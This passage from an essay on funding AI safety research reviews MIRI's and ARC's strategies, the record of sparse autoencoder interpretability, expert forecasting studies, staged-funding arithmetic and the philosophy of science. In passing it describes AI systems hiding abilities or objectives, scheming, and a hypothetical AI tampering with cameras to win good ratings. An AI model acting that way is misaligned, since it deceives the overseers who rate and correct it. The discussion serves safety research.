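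MIRI did not stop the project completely. Some researchers left or moved to other experiments, while others tried to rescue the original ideas. Soares still had some hope for the theory but recognised that time spent rescuing it could not be spent finding a better plan. MIRI also continued its older, more theoretical research on how to describe agents that reason about a world they are part of.

MIRI then spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better technical direction. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Its leaders no longer expected anyone to solve the technical problem in time. GPT-4 had made advanced AI seem closer, and politicians and the public had been more receptive to warnings than expected, which gave MIRI some hope of an international agreement to halt development. In its end-of-year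 update, MIRI called an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier research.

The failure of the 2017 project was therefore only part of the reason MIRI changed its mission. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, recorded her disagreement in the January update. She thought MIRI's advantage over other organisations was in research, and wanted it to do technical work that could support regulation.

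A reader of the update questioned how much MIRI's experience shows about the wider problem, since perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to it, and many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether, a substance they thought carried light, until Einstein showed that they did not need it. Progress had looked impossible because their concepts were wrong. This is a fair objection to the claim that fundamental research cannot succeed, but a poor reason for a particular group to continue, because a group with the wrong concepts may have no way of knowing it.

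### ARC's test against random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) kept its ambitious goal but adopted a clearer test of progress. Its researchers want to predict a neural network's behaviour by analysing its computations instead of observing its answers. For several years they had no standard for deciding when such a prediction was good enough. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, they decided in 2025 that the prediction should be at least as accurate as an estimate made by running the network on random inputs for the same amount of time.

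Testing on random inputs is a poor way to find rare catastrophes. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million, a test with 10,000 inputs has only about a 1% chance of including one of those inputs. ARC hopes to do better by using the structure of the computation. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each true for one input in a million. A researcher who knows this can estimate each condition's probability separately, with about 3 million samples in total, and multiply the results to get $10^{-18}$. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take about $10^{18}$ samples.

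The estimate in this example also depends heavily on the explanation being right. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

ARC's standard comes from the error of ordinary sampling. If there is time to run the network $N$ times, the estimate $\hat{\mu}$ of its average output $\mu$ should satisfy, on average:

$$(\hat{\mu}-\mu)^2 \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}}{N}$$

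Here $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the output, a measure of how much it changes from input to input. For a network that answers "yes" (1) half the time and "no" (0) otherwise, the variance is 0.25. With time for 10,000 runs, the typical error must be no more than 0.005. ARC expects a method that can match sampling in every case to greatly outperform sampling on trained networks, because training gives them more structure to exploit.

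The estimate must also be *mechanistic*. ARC has no formal definition of this, but the main rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose a network accepts about a million inputs, a rough analysis predicts an average output of 0, and the first 100 inputs tested all give 1. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic method would estimate about 0.0001, because it counts the 100 ones and keeps the prediction of 0 for the untested inputs. The estimate may change only when there is an explanation for the pattern. This rule is meant to protect against a model that behaves well on every test input and badly elsewhere.

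Unlike most interpretability researchers, ARC does not expect people to understand the explanation. It could be as long and unreadable as the network itself, provided an algorithm can use it. The argument that a complete explanation would be too long for a person to grasp therefore does not apply to ARC's plan. Finding the explanation is still difficult. ARC hopes to build it up during training, using no more compute than the training itself.

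ARC's results by early 2026 came from settings much simpler than a trained language model:

| Setting | ARC's progress |
|---|---|
| Share of points that lie on the correct side of several random boundaries | Matches sampling in theory and in practice |
| Average output of a multilayer perceptron with random weights | Beats sampling in experiments |
| Two-layer network with a trained second layer | Substantial progress, but no full solution |
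| Recurrent networks (which reuse the same weights at every step) with random weights | Unsolved, and probably much harder |

For random perceptrons, ARC used a method it had proposed years earlier. The algorithm calculates the averages, variances and more complex relationships between activations in one layer, then uses them to predict the same statistics for the next layer. The older work was useful once there was a test that could show where it succeeded. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd have also launched a contest, open to outsiders, to improve ARC's algorithms for random perceptrons.

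These results do not yet address the central difficulty, which is explaining the structure a network learns, because a network with random weights has learned nothing. An ARC researcher, writing in a personal capacity in 2026, said that the group did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to describe such structure and use it in an estimate, and that continued failure there would be "a huge red flag". ARC had also largely set aside an earlier idea, detecting when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reason, because nobody had managed to state it as a precise mathematical claim. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes related work on estimating the probability of rare outputs, which did use trained transformers, but only small ones with one to four layers.

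In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's returning executive director gave the programme about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. The director thought it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but gave less than a 50% chance to the programme's riskier assumption that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network.

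ARC's director estimated that its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%, including smaller benefits. In reply to a reader, the director conceded that one good argument against joining ARC is that existing safety methods may well be good enough in principle. The danger would then come from developers applying them badly, and ARC's research would not help much with that.

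The ARC director's forecast of a 10% chance of success is easy to defend whatever happens, since failure is the expected result. More useful to a funder is the director's forecast that, if ARC fails, there is a significant probability that it will know within 6 to 12 months. A funder can check in 2027 whether ARC has explained learned structure in at least one non-trivial case and, if it hasn't, whether it changes course.

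### What published histories leave out

Hendrycks remarked that most people change direction quietly. The available histories therefore over-represent groups willing to report failure, and these groups may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, Nanda's team said it had a lot of freedom to choose its work, and MIRI had already received more than $6 million in 2020 and was not holding a formal fundraiser when it announced that its main project had largely failed. A group whose next grant depends on good news has a stronger reason to continue a failing project, or to describe a new one without mentioning the old one. The programmes described here took one to three years to recognise a problem, but this range cannot be assumed to be typical, because programmes that never admit a problem leave no date to record.

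A research programme can end and still leave behind a test that improves other people's work. One example is causal scrubbing, which came from Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tried to solve the field's basic problem of how to measure whether an interpretation explains what a model does. Redwood later moved away from research on circuits, but other groups still try to meet the standard set by causal scrubbing, including the OpenAI team that trained sparse models.

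The end of a programme also does not show what would have happened if it had continued. Smith and colleagues said it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw in SAEs from a fixable one. Two studies by others after March 2025 show that some of the flaws were fixable, but they give little reason to think that the DeepMind team missed a breakthrough by leaving when it did. In 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen improved SAE steering by choosing features more carefully, but prompting still did better, and Korznikov and colleagues raised new doubts about the tests on which SAEs score well.

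The decision also depends on what else the researchers could do with their time. The SAE experiments led Smith and colleagues to suggest simple probes as monitors that need little compute, and Google later added probes to Gemini. Google might have done so anyway, but the team would not have learned how well probes worked if it had measured only how well its SAEs reconstructed activations.

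## How well experts predict which research will succeed

It is easy to call a result foreseeable after seeing it, as Dan Hendrycks did with the disappointing results from SAEs, so predictions written down beforehand are better evidence. Several critics of mechanistic interpretability published such predictions in 2023 and 2024. Researchers have also tested directly whether experts can predict the results of AI research.

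### What critics said in 2023

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that for almost anything people hoped to do with interpretability, some other method would probably work better. He rarely indicated how confident he was, and he said he had deliberately overstated his claims so that readers would dispute specific points. His wording is therefore a poor guide to what he expected.

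That December, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research debated Neel Nanda in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda, Shlegeris and Habryka, 2023). Greenblatt and Shlegeris, the sceptics, thought the field was far from useful but that it was still reasonable to bet some resources on it. The table compares claims from both texts with later results.

| Claim | Made in | Stated confidence | Later result | Verdict |
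|---|---|---|---|---|
| A probe is a better first choice than SAE features for detecting deception | Dialogue | "Currently the best technique" | A probe beat SAE features at detecting harmful intent, a related task | Supported |
| Simple approaches, such as asking the model questions, are a more promising way to expose scheming | Dialogue | "Reasonably likely to work" | Tools that use only text came top in *AuditBench* | Supported for planted flaws |
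| Planted flaws may be easier to interpret than natural ones | Dialogue | "Might be" | Internal tools looked better on models trained only on data about their secret | Partly supported |
| Nobody will soon explain why a model refuses a request | Dialogue | Would be "shocked" by a success | Researchers can control refusal with one direction, without a full explanation | Depends on what counts as explaining |
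| Other methods usually beat interpretability | Segerie | "Probably" | Simpler methods won most comparisons, but SAEs sometimes helped with discovery | Mostly supported |
| Interpretability explains behaviour only after someone has observed it | Segerie | "Mostly" | A circuit for closing brackets predicted new mistakes in a small model | One counterexample |
| Auditing a model for deception is out of reach | Segerie | No number | Three teams found a hidden objective, but another team missed a model that was hiding its abilities | Too vague to score |
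| Listing all of a model's features to rule out danger will fail | Segerie | "Doomed from the start" | Nobody has a complete list | No date, so not yet scorable |

The critics were broadly right, but few of their claims were precise enough for a funder to act on. For example, Segerie doubted that steering could do much that prompting couldn't, and he didn't know how anyone could use it reliably against deception. Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 could count against him, because it revealed misbehaviour that ordinary tests had missed. He could reply that the method was not reliable, or that steering is not really interpretability, a doubt he had also raised in 2023.

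Greenblatt argued that an explanation of a model must preserve about 99% of the model's advantage over simple word statistics, and giving a number makes his argument easier to check. He imagined replacing the model's components with what the explanation predicts, then measuring how much of that advantage survives. By his rough estimate, GPT-4 would perform no better than GPT-3.5 if less than 98% survived. An explanation that preserved 90% might therefore cover only abilities that weaker, safer models already had.

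OpenAI's results on GPT-4 the following June supported Greenblatt's general point, since OpenAI's SAE scored 98.2% on one measure but still lost much of the model's ability. That measure uses a different baseline from Greenblatt's figure, so this isn't an exact test of it. In the dialogue, Nanda called Greenblatt's argument compelling but replied that the difference that matters for safety may come from a few crucial places where GPT-4 succeeds and GPT-3.5 fails. In that case, researchers might not need to explain 99% of everything, though later results have not settled this.

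SAE researchers were too optimistic about some of their own experiments. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*) and Kantamneni and colleagues both expected SAE probes to do better than they did. This doesn't show that critics are better forecasters in general. People remember the critics who turned out to be right, and someone who predicts that every new method will do worse than a simple one will often be right without knowing anything about the method.

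### Casper's ten predictions

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made predictions that are much easier to score. On 5 May 2024 he gave a probability for each of ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might do. The prediction market site Manifold reproduces the list in *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. The paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, came out later that month, and Casper (2024) graded the results himself in *EIS XIII*.

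| What the paper would do | Probability | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| Have people judge whether the inputs that activate a feature make sense together | 99% | Yes |
| Strengthen or weaken hand-picked features | 95% | Yes |
| Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tune a model through its SAE features and beat methods such as LoRA | 20% | No |
| Show that a model running through its SAE loses abilities absent from the SAE's training data | 20% | No |
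| Remove a harmful behaviour present in the SAE's training data, as well as rival methods could | 25% | No |
| Find and fix a flaw absent from that data | 5% | No |
| Detect unusual inputs by their high reconstruction error | 15% | No |
| Make a model more robust by training it while disturbing its SAE features | 10% | No |
| Make edits that nobody had chosen to suit the SAE | 5% | No |

Everything he thought more likely than not happened, and nothing else did. He still concluded that the paper had fallen short of his expectations, using this score:

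$$\text{score} = \sum_i (o_i - p_i) = 3 - 3.74 = -0.74$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability Casper gave event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The probabilities add up to 3.74, so he expected between three and four successes, and there were three. This score measures how well the paper did relative to the forecast, not how accurate the forecast was. Accuracy is commonly measured by the average squared difference between probability and outcome, where lower is better. Casper's forecasts score 0.022, while giving every event a probability of 50% would score 0.25.

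That is an excellent result, but part of the test was easy. Casper expected the first three items because earlier papers had already done similar things. He thought the other seven would show practical value more convincingly, and he gave them probabilities that add up to 1, so he expected one success. There were none, and someone who gave all seven a probability of zero would have scored better than he did. But if the seven events were independent and his probabilities were right, there was still a 33% chance of no successes, so this is weak evidence that he was too hopeful.

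The predictions were also partly about what Anthropic would choose to publish. If a team had tested whether an SAE can detect jailbreaks but saved the result for a separate paper, Casper would have marked the item as a failure. The Manifold market allowed for this because its question was whether anyone would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. It resolved to "no", but its creator had presumed that answer and invited objections, without a systematic search. Eight successes would have required at least five of the seven harder items, and the result does not show how many of those anyone achieved.

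Casper wrote that some of his earlier predictions about interpretability had been wrong. One good set of ten predictions is not enough to show that he can forecast the field, but the format is worth copying. With dates and probabilities, researchers can combine many such sets and check whether events given a 20% probability happen about a fifth of the time.

### Guessing which of two ideas will win

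Experiments can provide more data by testing predictions of smaller research results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of ideas with the same goal from conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model. They described each idea without its results and asked which one had done better on more benchmarks.

Wen and colleagues recruited 25 specialists in language processing, 68% of whom had published on the topic they judged. Five specialists considered each pair, and each spent about nine minutes on it. The specialists were compared with a version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a tool for finding related papers.

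| Forecaster | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five specialists | 45 | 48.9% |
| Best specialist on each topic | 45 | 60.0% |
| Trained language model | 45 | 64.4% |
| Trained language model, all published pairs | 1,585 | 77.0% |
| Trained language model, unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% |

The specialists' majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, which is about chance. Their true accuracy could plausibly be from 35% to 63%, and the model's accuracy on the same kind of pair could be from 50% to 77%. The experiment therefore gives no sign that the specialists could do this task, but it is weaker evidence that the model is better.

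The specialists also agreed with each other only slightly more than they would have by guessing. On average, a specialist's answer matched the majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compared to the agreement between reviewers at a leading conference. Five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's vote helps to decide it. The best specialists' 60% accuracy is not evidence of skill either, because the researchers picked them using their scores on the same pairs. If five people guess independently on nine pairs, the best of them will get about 69% right on average.

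A preference for complexity may explain some of the errors. The specialists often chose the more mathematically complex idea in pairs where it had lost. Nanda and colleagues admitted to a similar preference for sophisticated techniques when they looked back on their work on SAEs.

The result on unpublished ideas is the closest to a real forecast, because the model could not have seen the answers. Each pair set a new idea against an existing method, and the model was right on 21 of 33, which is not enough to rule out guessing. Judging that figure also requires knowing how often the existing method won. If it won at least 21 pairs, always picking it would have done at least as well as the model.

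In a follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 public leaderboards. They trained a small, 8-billion-parameter model that chose the winner in 77.1% of 869 test pairs. GPT-5, a much larger model without this training, chose correctly in 61.1%. The gain from training suggests that past results contain patterns that help to predict others. However, the main test used ideas from the same years as the training data, so it measures a model's ability to sort past results more than its ability to predict future ones. Mule and colleagues built a second test from papers published in 2024 or later, in fields outside language processing, and reported that some of the skill carried over.

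Both experiments used existing benchmarks, where a better score had an agreed meaning. But in early 2024, SAE researchers relied mainly on reconstruction error, so even correctly predicting which design would score best would have been little help in judging that design's value for safety.

### Ratings before and after the work

Funders usually have to rate proposals rather than choose the better of two. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well such ratings predict the quality of the finished work. They gave 43 researchers each a randomly chosen idea to carry out for a new way of prompting language models. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, produced the other 24.

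Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the idea and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the central method. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews. The table compares their ratings with those other reviewers gave the same ideas before anyone tried them. The last column gives the correlation between the early and later ratings, where 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 would mean none.

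| Ideas and rating (1–10) | Before | After | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.02 |
| Human, excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 0.21 |
| Human, overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 0.16 |
| AI, effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.17 |
| AI, excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −0.32 |
| AI, overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −0.09 |

The ratings of the AI ideas fell much further than those of the human ideas. Reviewers rated the AI ideas significantly higher than the human ideas before the work was done and lower afterwards, although the later difference was not significant when each idea was counted once.

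The human ideas are more relevant to funding decisions by experts. Their average effectiveness rating hardly changed, so reviewers seem to have judged the group correctly. But the correlation between early and later ratings was almost zero, so the early ratings did not identify the ideas that would work best. An accurate average does not help a funder choose among proposals. With only 19 human ideas, though, a real correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 could easily go unnoticed.

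The reviewers' comments suggest why early ratings were unreliable. Before the work was done, some reviewers praised an idea on the assumption that its experiments would succeed. They rarely mentioned missing baselines or high computing costs, but often complained about them once there were results. One AI idea for making a chatbot more empathetic worked little better than asking the chatbot for empathy. Asking reviewers to name the best simple alternative might catch some of these problems earlier, though the study did not test this.

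These projects took about 100 hours each and followed a fixed method. A research programme has years to drop a bad idea and try another, so its success depends less on whether the original proposal was right. Its reviewers also have to predict how well the researchers will respond to failure, which neither experiment measured.

### A ranking of safety research areas

For *Expert Survey* (O’Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked 53 specialists about 105 areas of technical AI safety and security research. Each specialist rated some of the areas for importance and for tractability (how likely further work was to make progress).

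The summary of *Expert Survey* lists tests for specific dangerous abilities, research on how new abilities emerge as models grow, and oversight of AI agents among the most promising areas. Interpretability is not among these examples, but the summary names only a few areas, so the omission doesn't show that it ranked low. The examples fit the move towards practical work that Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced later that year.

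Small differences in such a ranking mean little. If each specialist had rated a fifth of the areas, each area would have received about ten ratings. On a five-point scale where individual ratings typically differ from the average by one point, the average of ten ratings has a margin of error of about 0.6. A different group of specialists could easily reverse the order of two areas whose averages are 0.3 apart.

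An average can also hide the most important disagreement. Gao and Hendrycks might agree that a complete understanding of a frontier model would be important but disagree about whether anyone can achieve it. Separate scores for importance and tractability, and the spread of answers for each, would be more useful to a funder than one combined position. Surveys of this kind can't show whether the respondents are right until someone compares their ratings with what the research later achieved.

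### When social programmes expand

Economists have seen more promising early results shrink, because governments often expand social programmes after a successful trial. John List, an economist at the University of Chicago, has studied the causes with Omar Al-Ubaydli, Dana Suskind and others. One cause is the *false positive*, a trial that appears to succeed by chance. For example, if 10 out of 100 programmes work, trials that detect 80% of those and wrongly approve 5% of the rest will produce an average of 8 true successes and 4.5 false ones. More than a third of the apparent successes would be false.

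Effects also shrink when the people or places in the trial were unusually favourable, or when costs rise as a programme grows. Smaller school classes are a well-documented example. In the 1980s, Tennessee randomly assigned more than 11,000 young pupils to classes of different sizes, and those in classes of 13 to 17 learned more than those in classes of 22 to 25. In 1996, California began to reduce early-grade classes statewide from about 30 pupils to 20. It suddenly needed thousands more teachers, and many of those it hired were inexperienced or not fully qualified.

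Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin found in *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement* (2009) that smaller classes did raise test scores when everything else was equal, as the trial had concluded. In some schools, however, the expansion lowered the quality of teachers, on which the trial's result had depended, and this cancelled part or all of the gain.

Interpretability has all three problems. The circuit found for a nonsense rule was a false positive, many of the best explanations come from tasks that researchers chose because they were simple, and the compute needed to train sparse autoencoders rises steeply with their size.

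The comparison fits less well when a finished method is used more widely. A state that hires a thousand teachers may end up with some who are less skilled than the first, but a probe is a short list of numbers, so every copy works equally well. Researchers do have to train the probe or SAE again when a developer releases a new model.

A more serious difference is that California's schools already existed. Before paying for the full programme, the state could have tried smaller classes in a random sample of schools, using the teachers it could actually hire. Nobody can sample AI models that developers have not built yet. The method itself may also change future models. For example, a monitor could work in a fair trial on current models but fail later because developers had trained new models against it.

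## Deciding whether early evidence justifies more investment

Experts are poor at picking which research will succeed, so a funder may do better by paying for a programme in stages and deciding after each stage whether to continue. A calculation with invented numbers shows when this helps.

Suppose the first stage of a programme costs 1 unit of money, completing it costs another 9, and success is worth 60. The chance of success is 10%. A funder who commits to both stages at the start loses 4 units on average, because a 10% chance of 60 is worth 6 and the work costs 10.

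Now suppose the first stage ends in a test that 80% of good programmes (those that would succeed if completed) and 20% of bad ones pass. Out of 100 programmes, 8 of the 10 good ones and 18 of the 90 bad ones pass, so a programme that passes has a 31% chance of success (8 in 26). If the funder completes only the programmes that pass, the 100 programmes cost 334 units in total and return 480, a gain of about 1.5 units per programme.

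A toy demonstration is less informative. If 95% of good programmes pass it and 80% of bad ones do too, a pass raises the chance of success only to 12%. Completing the programme costs 9 and success is worth 60, so continuing is justified only if that chance is at least 15%, and the funder should stop even after a pass.

| Test at the end of the first stage | Chance of a useful success after a pass | Average gain from completing after a pass | Average gain from the whole plan |
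|---|---|---|---|
| Better test | 31% | +9.5 | +1.5 |
| Toy demonstration | 12% | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| Better test, but only half of successes arrive in time | 15% | +0.2 | −0.9 |

The last column assumes that the funder completes every programme that passes. In the bottom row, the programme is not worth starting. But a funder who has already paid for the first stage and seen the programme pass should complete it, because stopping would not recover that money.

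The two tests differ in how much more often good programmes pass than bad ones:

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})}$$

To reach 15%, the funder needs the last fraction to be at least about 1.6. It is 4 for the better test but only 1.2 for the toy demonstration. A test also has no value if its result cannot change the decision. If the chance of success started at 50%, it would still be 20% after the programme failed the better test, above the required 15%, so the funder would complete the programme either way.

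The calculation can show a funder which numbers to learn about, but it cannot settle a real grant decision. The plan with the better test breaks even if the initial chance is 6.6% instead of 10%, or if success is worth 42 instead of 60, and nobody can estimate either number that precisely for new research.

### Looking for the fatal problem first

The same reasoning applies to the order of work within a project. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Steinhardt (2018) observed that researchers tend to begin with the easy parts. If the hard part then turns out to be impossible, they have wasted the earlier work. Steinhardt advised starting with whatever gives the most information per unit of time.

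In one example, task A takes 12 hours and has a 90% chance of success, while task B takes 2 hours and has a 65% chance. The project needs both. Starting with A gives a 10% chance of saving the 2 hours for B, or 0.2 hours on average. Starting with B gives a 35% chance of saving 12 hours, or 4.2 hours on average. This assumes that a failure becomes clear only at the end of a task. If it can become clear at any moment, researchers can rank tasks by their failure rate:

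$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln p}{t}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success and $t$ is the time the task takes. The rate is about 0.009 per hour for A and 0.215 for B, so B should still come first. The two methods can rank tasks differently in close cases, and the probabilities are guesses, so only large differences matter.

For much of 2024, SAE researchers in effect worked on reducing reconstruction error, which took a long time and was likely to succeed, before comparing SAEs with an ordinary probe, which was quick but had an uncertain outcome.

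Miranda (2026) teaches a similar rule at Stanford, which is to find the biggest uncertainty in a project and reduce it first. Miranda treats speed as a separate skill. This difference from Steinhardt's rule matters for safety research because the biggest uncertainty may be whether dangerous systems will resemble today's models, and no affordable experiment can settle that.

Steinhardt also recommended measuring a *ceiling* by replacing a difficult component with one that is given the correct answer. To find the ceiling for an interpretability tool such as an SAE, researchers could give an auditor a correct, handwritten clue about a model's hidden flaw. If the auditor still missed the flaw, a better SAE would not help. The *AuditBench* agent did miss flaws even when an SAE gave it good clues.

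The evidence for Steinhardt's approach is mainly personal. Steinhardt made little progress for over a year before adopting it and finished a project about every four months afterwards, though other changes contributed. Steinhardt also warns against reading too much into early failures. If a method has three interdependent steps and ten ways to do each, there are 1,000 versions of it, and a failed experiment has tested only one. Researchers need to know why that one failed before they can rule out the others.

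Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, looked for fatal problems before running any experiment. He alternated between proposing a way to train a safe AI system and thinking of a plausible story in which it fails badly. For example, developers might train an AI to predict what cameras will show after each possible action, ask people to rate the predicted videos, and have the AI take the action with the best rating. In his story, the AI finds a plan that tampers with the cameras so that they show something people like. He didn't know how likely this was, but a plausible story was enough for him to look for a better proposal.

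Toy settings suit this approach because a method that is supposed to work in every case has to work in simple ones. A toy case can therefore refute the method, though success there would prove little about a frontier model. For SAEs, one failure story could have been that a feature for deception is too rare for the SAE to learn. Researchers could have proposed this in 2022 and tested it with any rare concept, much as Anthropic's team did in 2024 when it looked for features for London boroughs.

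Failure stories also need checking for plausibility. One of Christiano's required an AI to simulate the physics of the computer it was running on in full detail, which is impossible, so he had to find a more plausible version. His standard is very strict, and he gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that met it. A funder who insisted on that standard would reject imperfect but useful methods such as probes.

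### Programmes that predict and programmes that only repair themselves

The philosopher Imre Lakatos asked when scientists may reasonably keep working on a theory that has failed a test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that a theory rarely predicts anything on its own. To predict where a planet will be, astronomers need Newton's laws and assumptions about the masses and positions of other bodies. If the prediction fails, they can keep the laws, which Lakatos called the *hard core*, and change an assumption. A stubborn researcher can therefore defend almost any theory, because one failed test can't refute its core.

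Lakatos judged a series of theories instead of a single one. A programme is *progressive* if each new version predicts something unexpected and some of these predictions come true. It is *degenerating* if the new versions predict nothing new or if their new predictions keep failing. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, he requires a theory to have confirmed content beyond that of its predecessor or rival. For interpretability, this is close to requiring that a method beat the baseline.

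The hard core of SAE research is the claim that activations are sums of separate directions. Researchers can change an SAE's design, size and training data without giving up this claim. When SAE probes did poorly at detecting harmful intent, Google DeepMind's team retrained the SAEs on chat data. Such a change is legitimate if it also leads to new predictions that succeed. OpenAI's circuit for closing brackets is a better example of progress, because researchers used it to predict that the model would make mistakes on long lists before they tested for them.

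Lakatos later accepted that a known fact can count as new evidence if nobody designed the theory to explain it. Einstein designed his theory to solve other problems, but it also explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than 50 years. Similarly, predicting old data is some evidence for an explanation of a network, as long as the researchers didn't use those data to build it.

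Lakatos also described how a busy programme can drift from its original question. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out to show how evidence partly confirms scientific theories. Researchers in his programme solved one sub-problem after another and, in Lakatos's view, ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Research on dead features carries a similar risk, since dead features are a problem only for people who use SAEs. A funder can ask what share of a programme's results concern problems that its own method created. A high share is a warning sign, but it doesn't settle whether the programme is worth funding, because every engineering project has to fix its tools.

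Such labels can be wrong. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's help, argued that environmental explanations of differences in IQ scores between groups were degenerating compared with hereditary ones. In 1987 James Flynn published evidence of large rises in scores between generations, which heredity could not explain. The environmental programme then became the stronger of the two.

Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher and friend of Lakatos, argued that this possibility creates a dilemma. Agencies that stop funding degenerating programmes will end some that would have recovered, but the label has no practical meaning if nobody acts on it. Lakatos replied that he was appraising programmes, not advising funders, which left the dilemma unresolved. Staged funding partly resolves it. A funder can cut a programme to a small team that could notice a recovery, although this still costs money and the team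 may achieve too little for anyone to notice.

### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished *accepting* a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from *pursuing* it, which means deciding that it deserves more work (Fischer 2025, *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*). New theories have nearly always had less testing than established ones, so scientists who worked only on theories they accepted would never develop new ones. *What Should We Do in Science?* adds that a new programme cannot have achieved much success before anyone develops it, so actual success is a poor standard for deciding whether to start.

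The evidence for SAEs can therefore be too weak for a company to rely on when it releases a model, but strong enough to justify a research grant. The two decisions need different standards. A promising experiment does not show that a monitor is safe to use, but it may justify further work on one that is still unreliable.

Laudan's rule was to pursue whichever line of research is solving problems fastest. In *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, von Eckardt (1990) criticised this rule with reference to a dispute over whether cognitive science was worth pursuing. Fischer objects that the rule gives little help in advance, because Laudan does not explain how to count problems or weigh their importance. For example, in early 2024, SAE research would have seemed to be making rapid progress if judged by reductions in reconstruction error, but almost no progress if judged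 by the number of practical tasks on which SAEs beat simpler methods.

Fischer prefers an approach that goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, which weighs what researchers might learn, and how likely they are to learn it, against the cost. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, develop this approach for theories. They distinguish whether an idea is worth pursuing at all from whether it is a better use of resources than the alternatives. They expect knowledgeable judges, not a formula, to weigh qualities such as explanatory power, and to do so consistently from case to case. For example, a funder who rejects one theoretical programme for lack of results should be able to explain why another with equally few results deserves a grant.

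Fischer also describes experiments that are valuable whatever the result. Before physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012, they agreed that ruling it out would also advance the field. A funder should look for first stages with this property. The harmful-intent experiment came fairly close to this standard, since it helped the DeepMind team redirect its work even though SAEs did badly. But Marks disputed what the failure showed, and an experiment is only valuable either way if people agree beforehand how to interpret both results.

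### High-risk grants and varied portfolios

Some funders deliberately back work that will probably fail. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder, called this "hits-based giving" and wrote that it was open to projects more than 90% likely to fail if their expected value was high enough. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, repeated in November 2025 that its biggest successes often come from ideas that seem unlikely to work.

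A grant can be good despite a high chance of failure, but that chance is not a reason to make it. The invented programme has a 90% chance of failure and success is worth 60 units, so committing the full cost of 10 at once loses money on average. Success would have to be worth more than 100 units to justify that cost. In safety research the value of success is a guess, so a funder could reach either answer by changing the guess.

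A funder can also check how often its risky grants succeed. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed such a study in 2016 and offered $1,500 to anyone who carried it out. A short record is weak evidence, because a funder whose grants each have a 10% chance of success has a 12% chance of seeing no successes in 20 grants. Successes are also harder to identify in safety research, because when a catastrophe never happens, there is no clear sign of which grant prevented it.

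The calculation leaves out one benefit of a small first grant. Open Philanthropy has found that its willingness to fund a cause affects which opportunities it hears about, so it sometimes makes grants to learn what is available. In a young field, this benefit could justify a first stage that would otherwise lose a little money, but it is a weaker argument for the expensive second stage.

Spreading money over several programmes helps much more if they would fail for different reasons. Ten independent programmes, each with a 10% chance of success, have a 65% chance of producing at least one success. If all ten instead depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being true, and each has a 50% chance of success if it is true, each programme still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success is only about 20%. Ten designs for a sparse autoencoder are much more like the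 second group, because they share basic assumptions.

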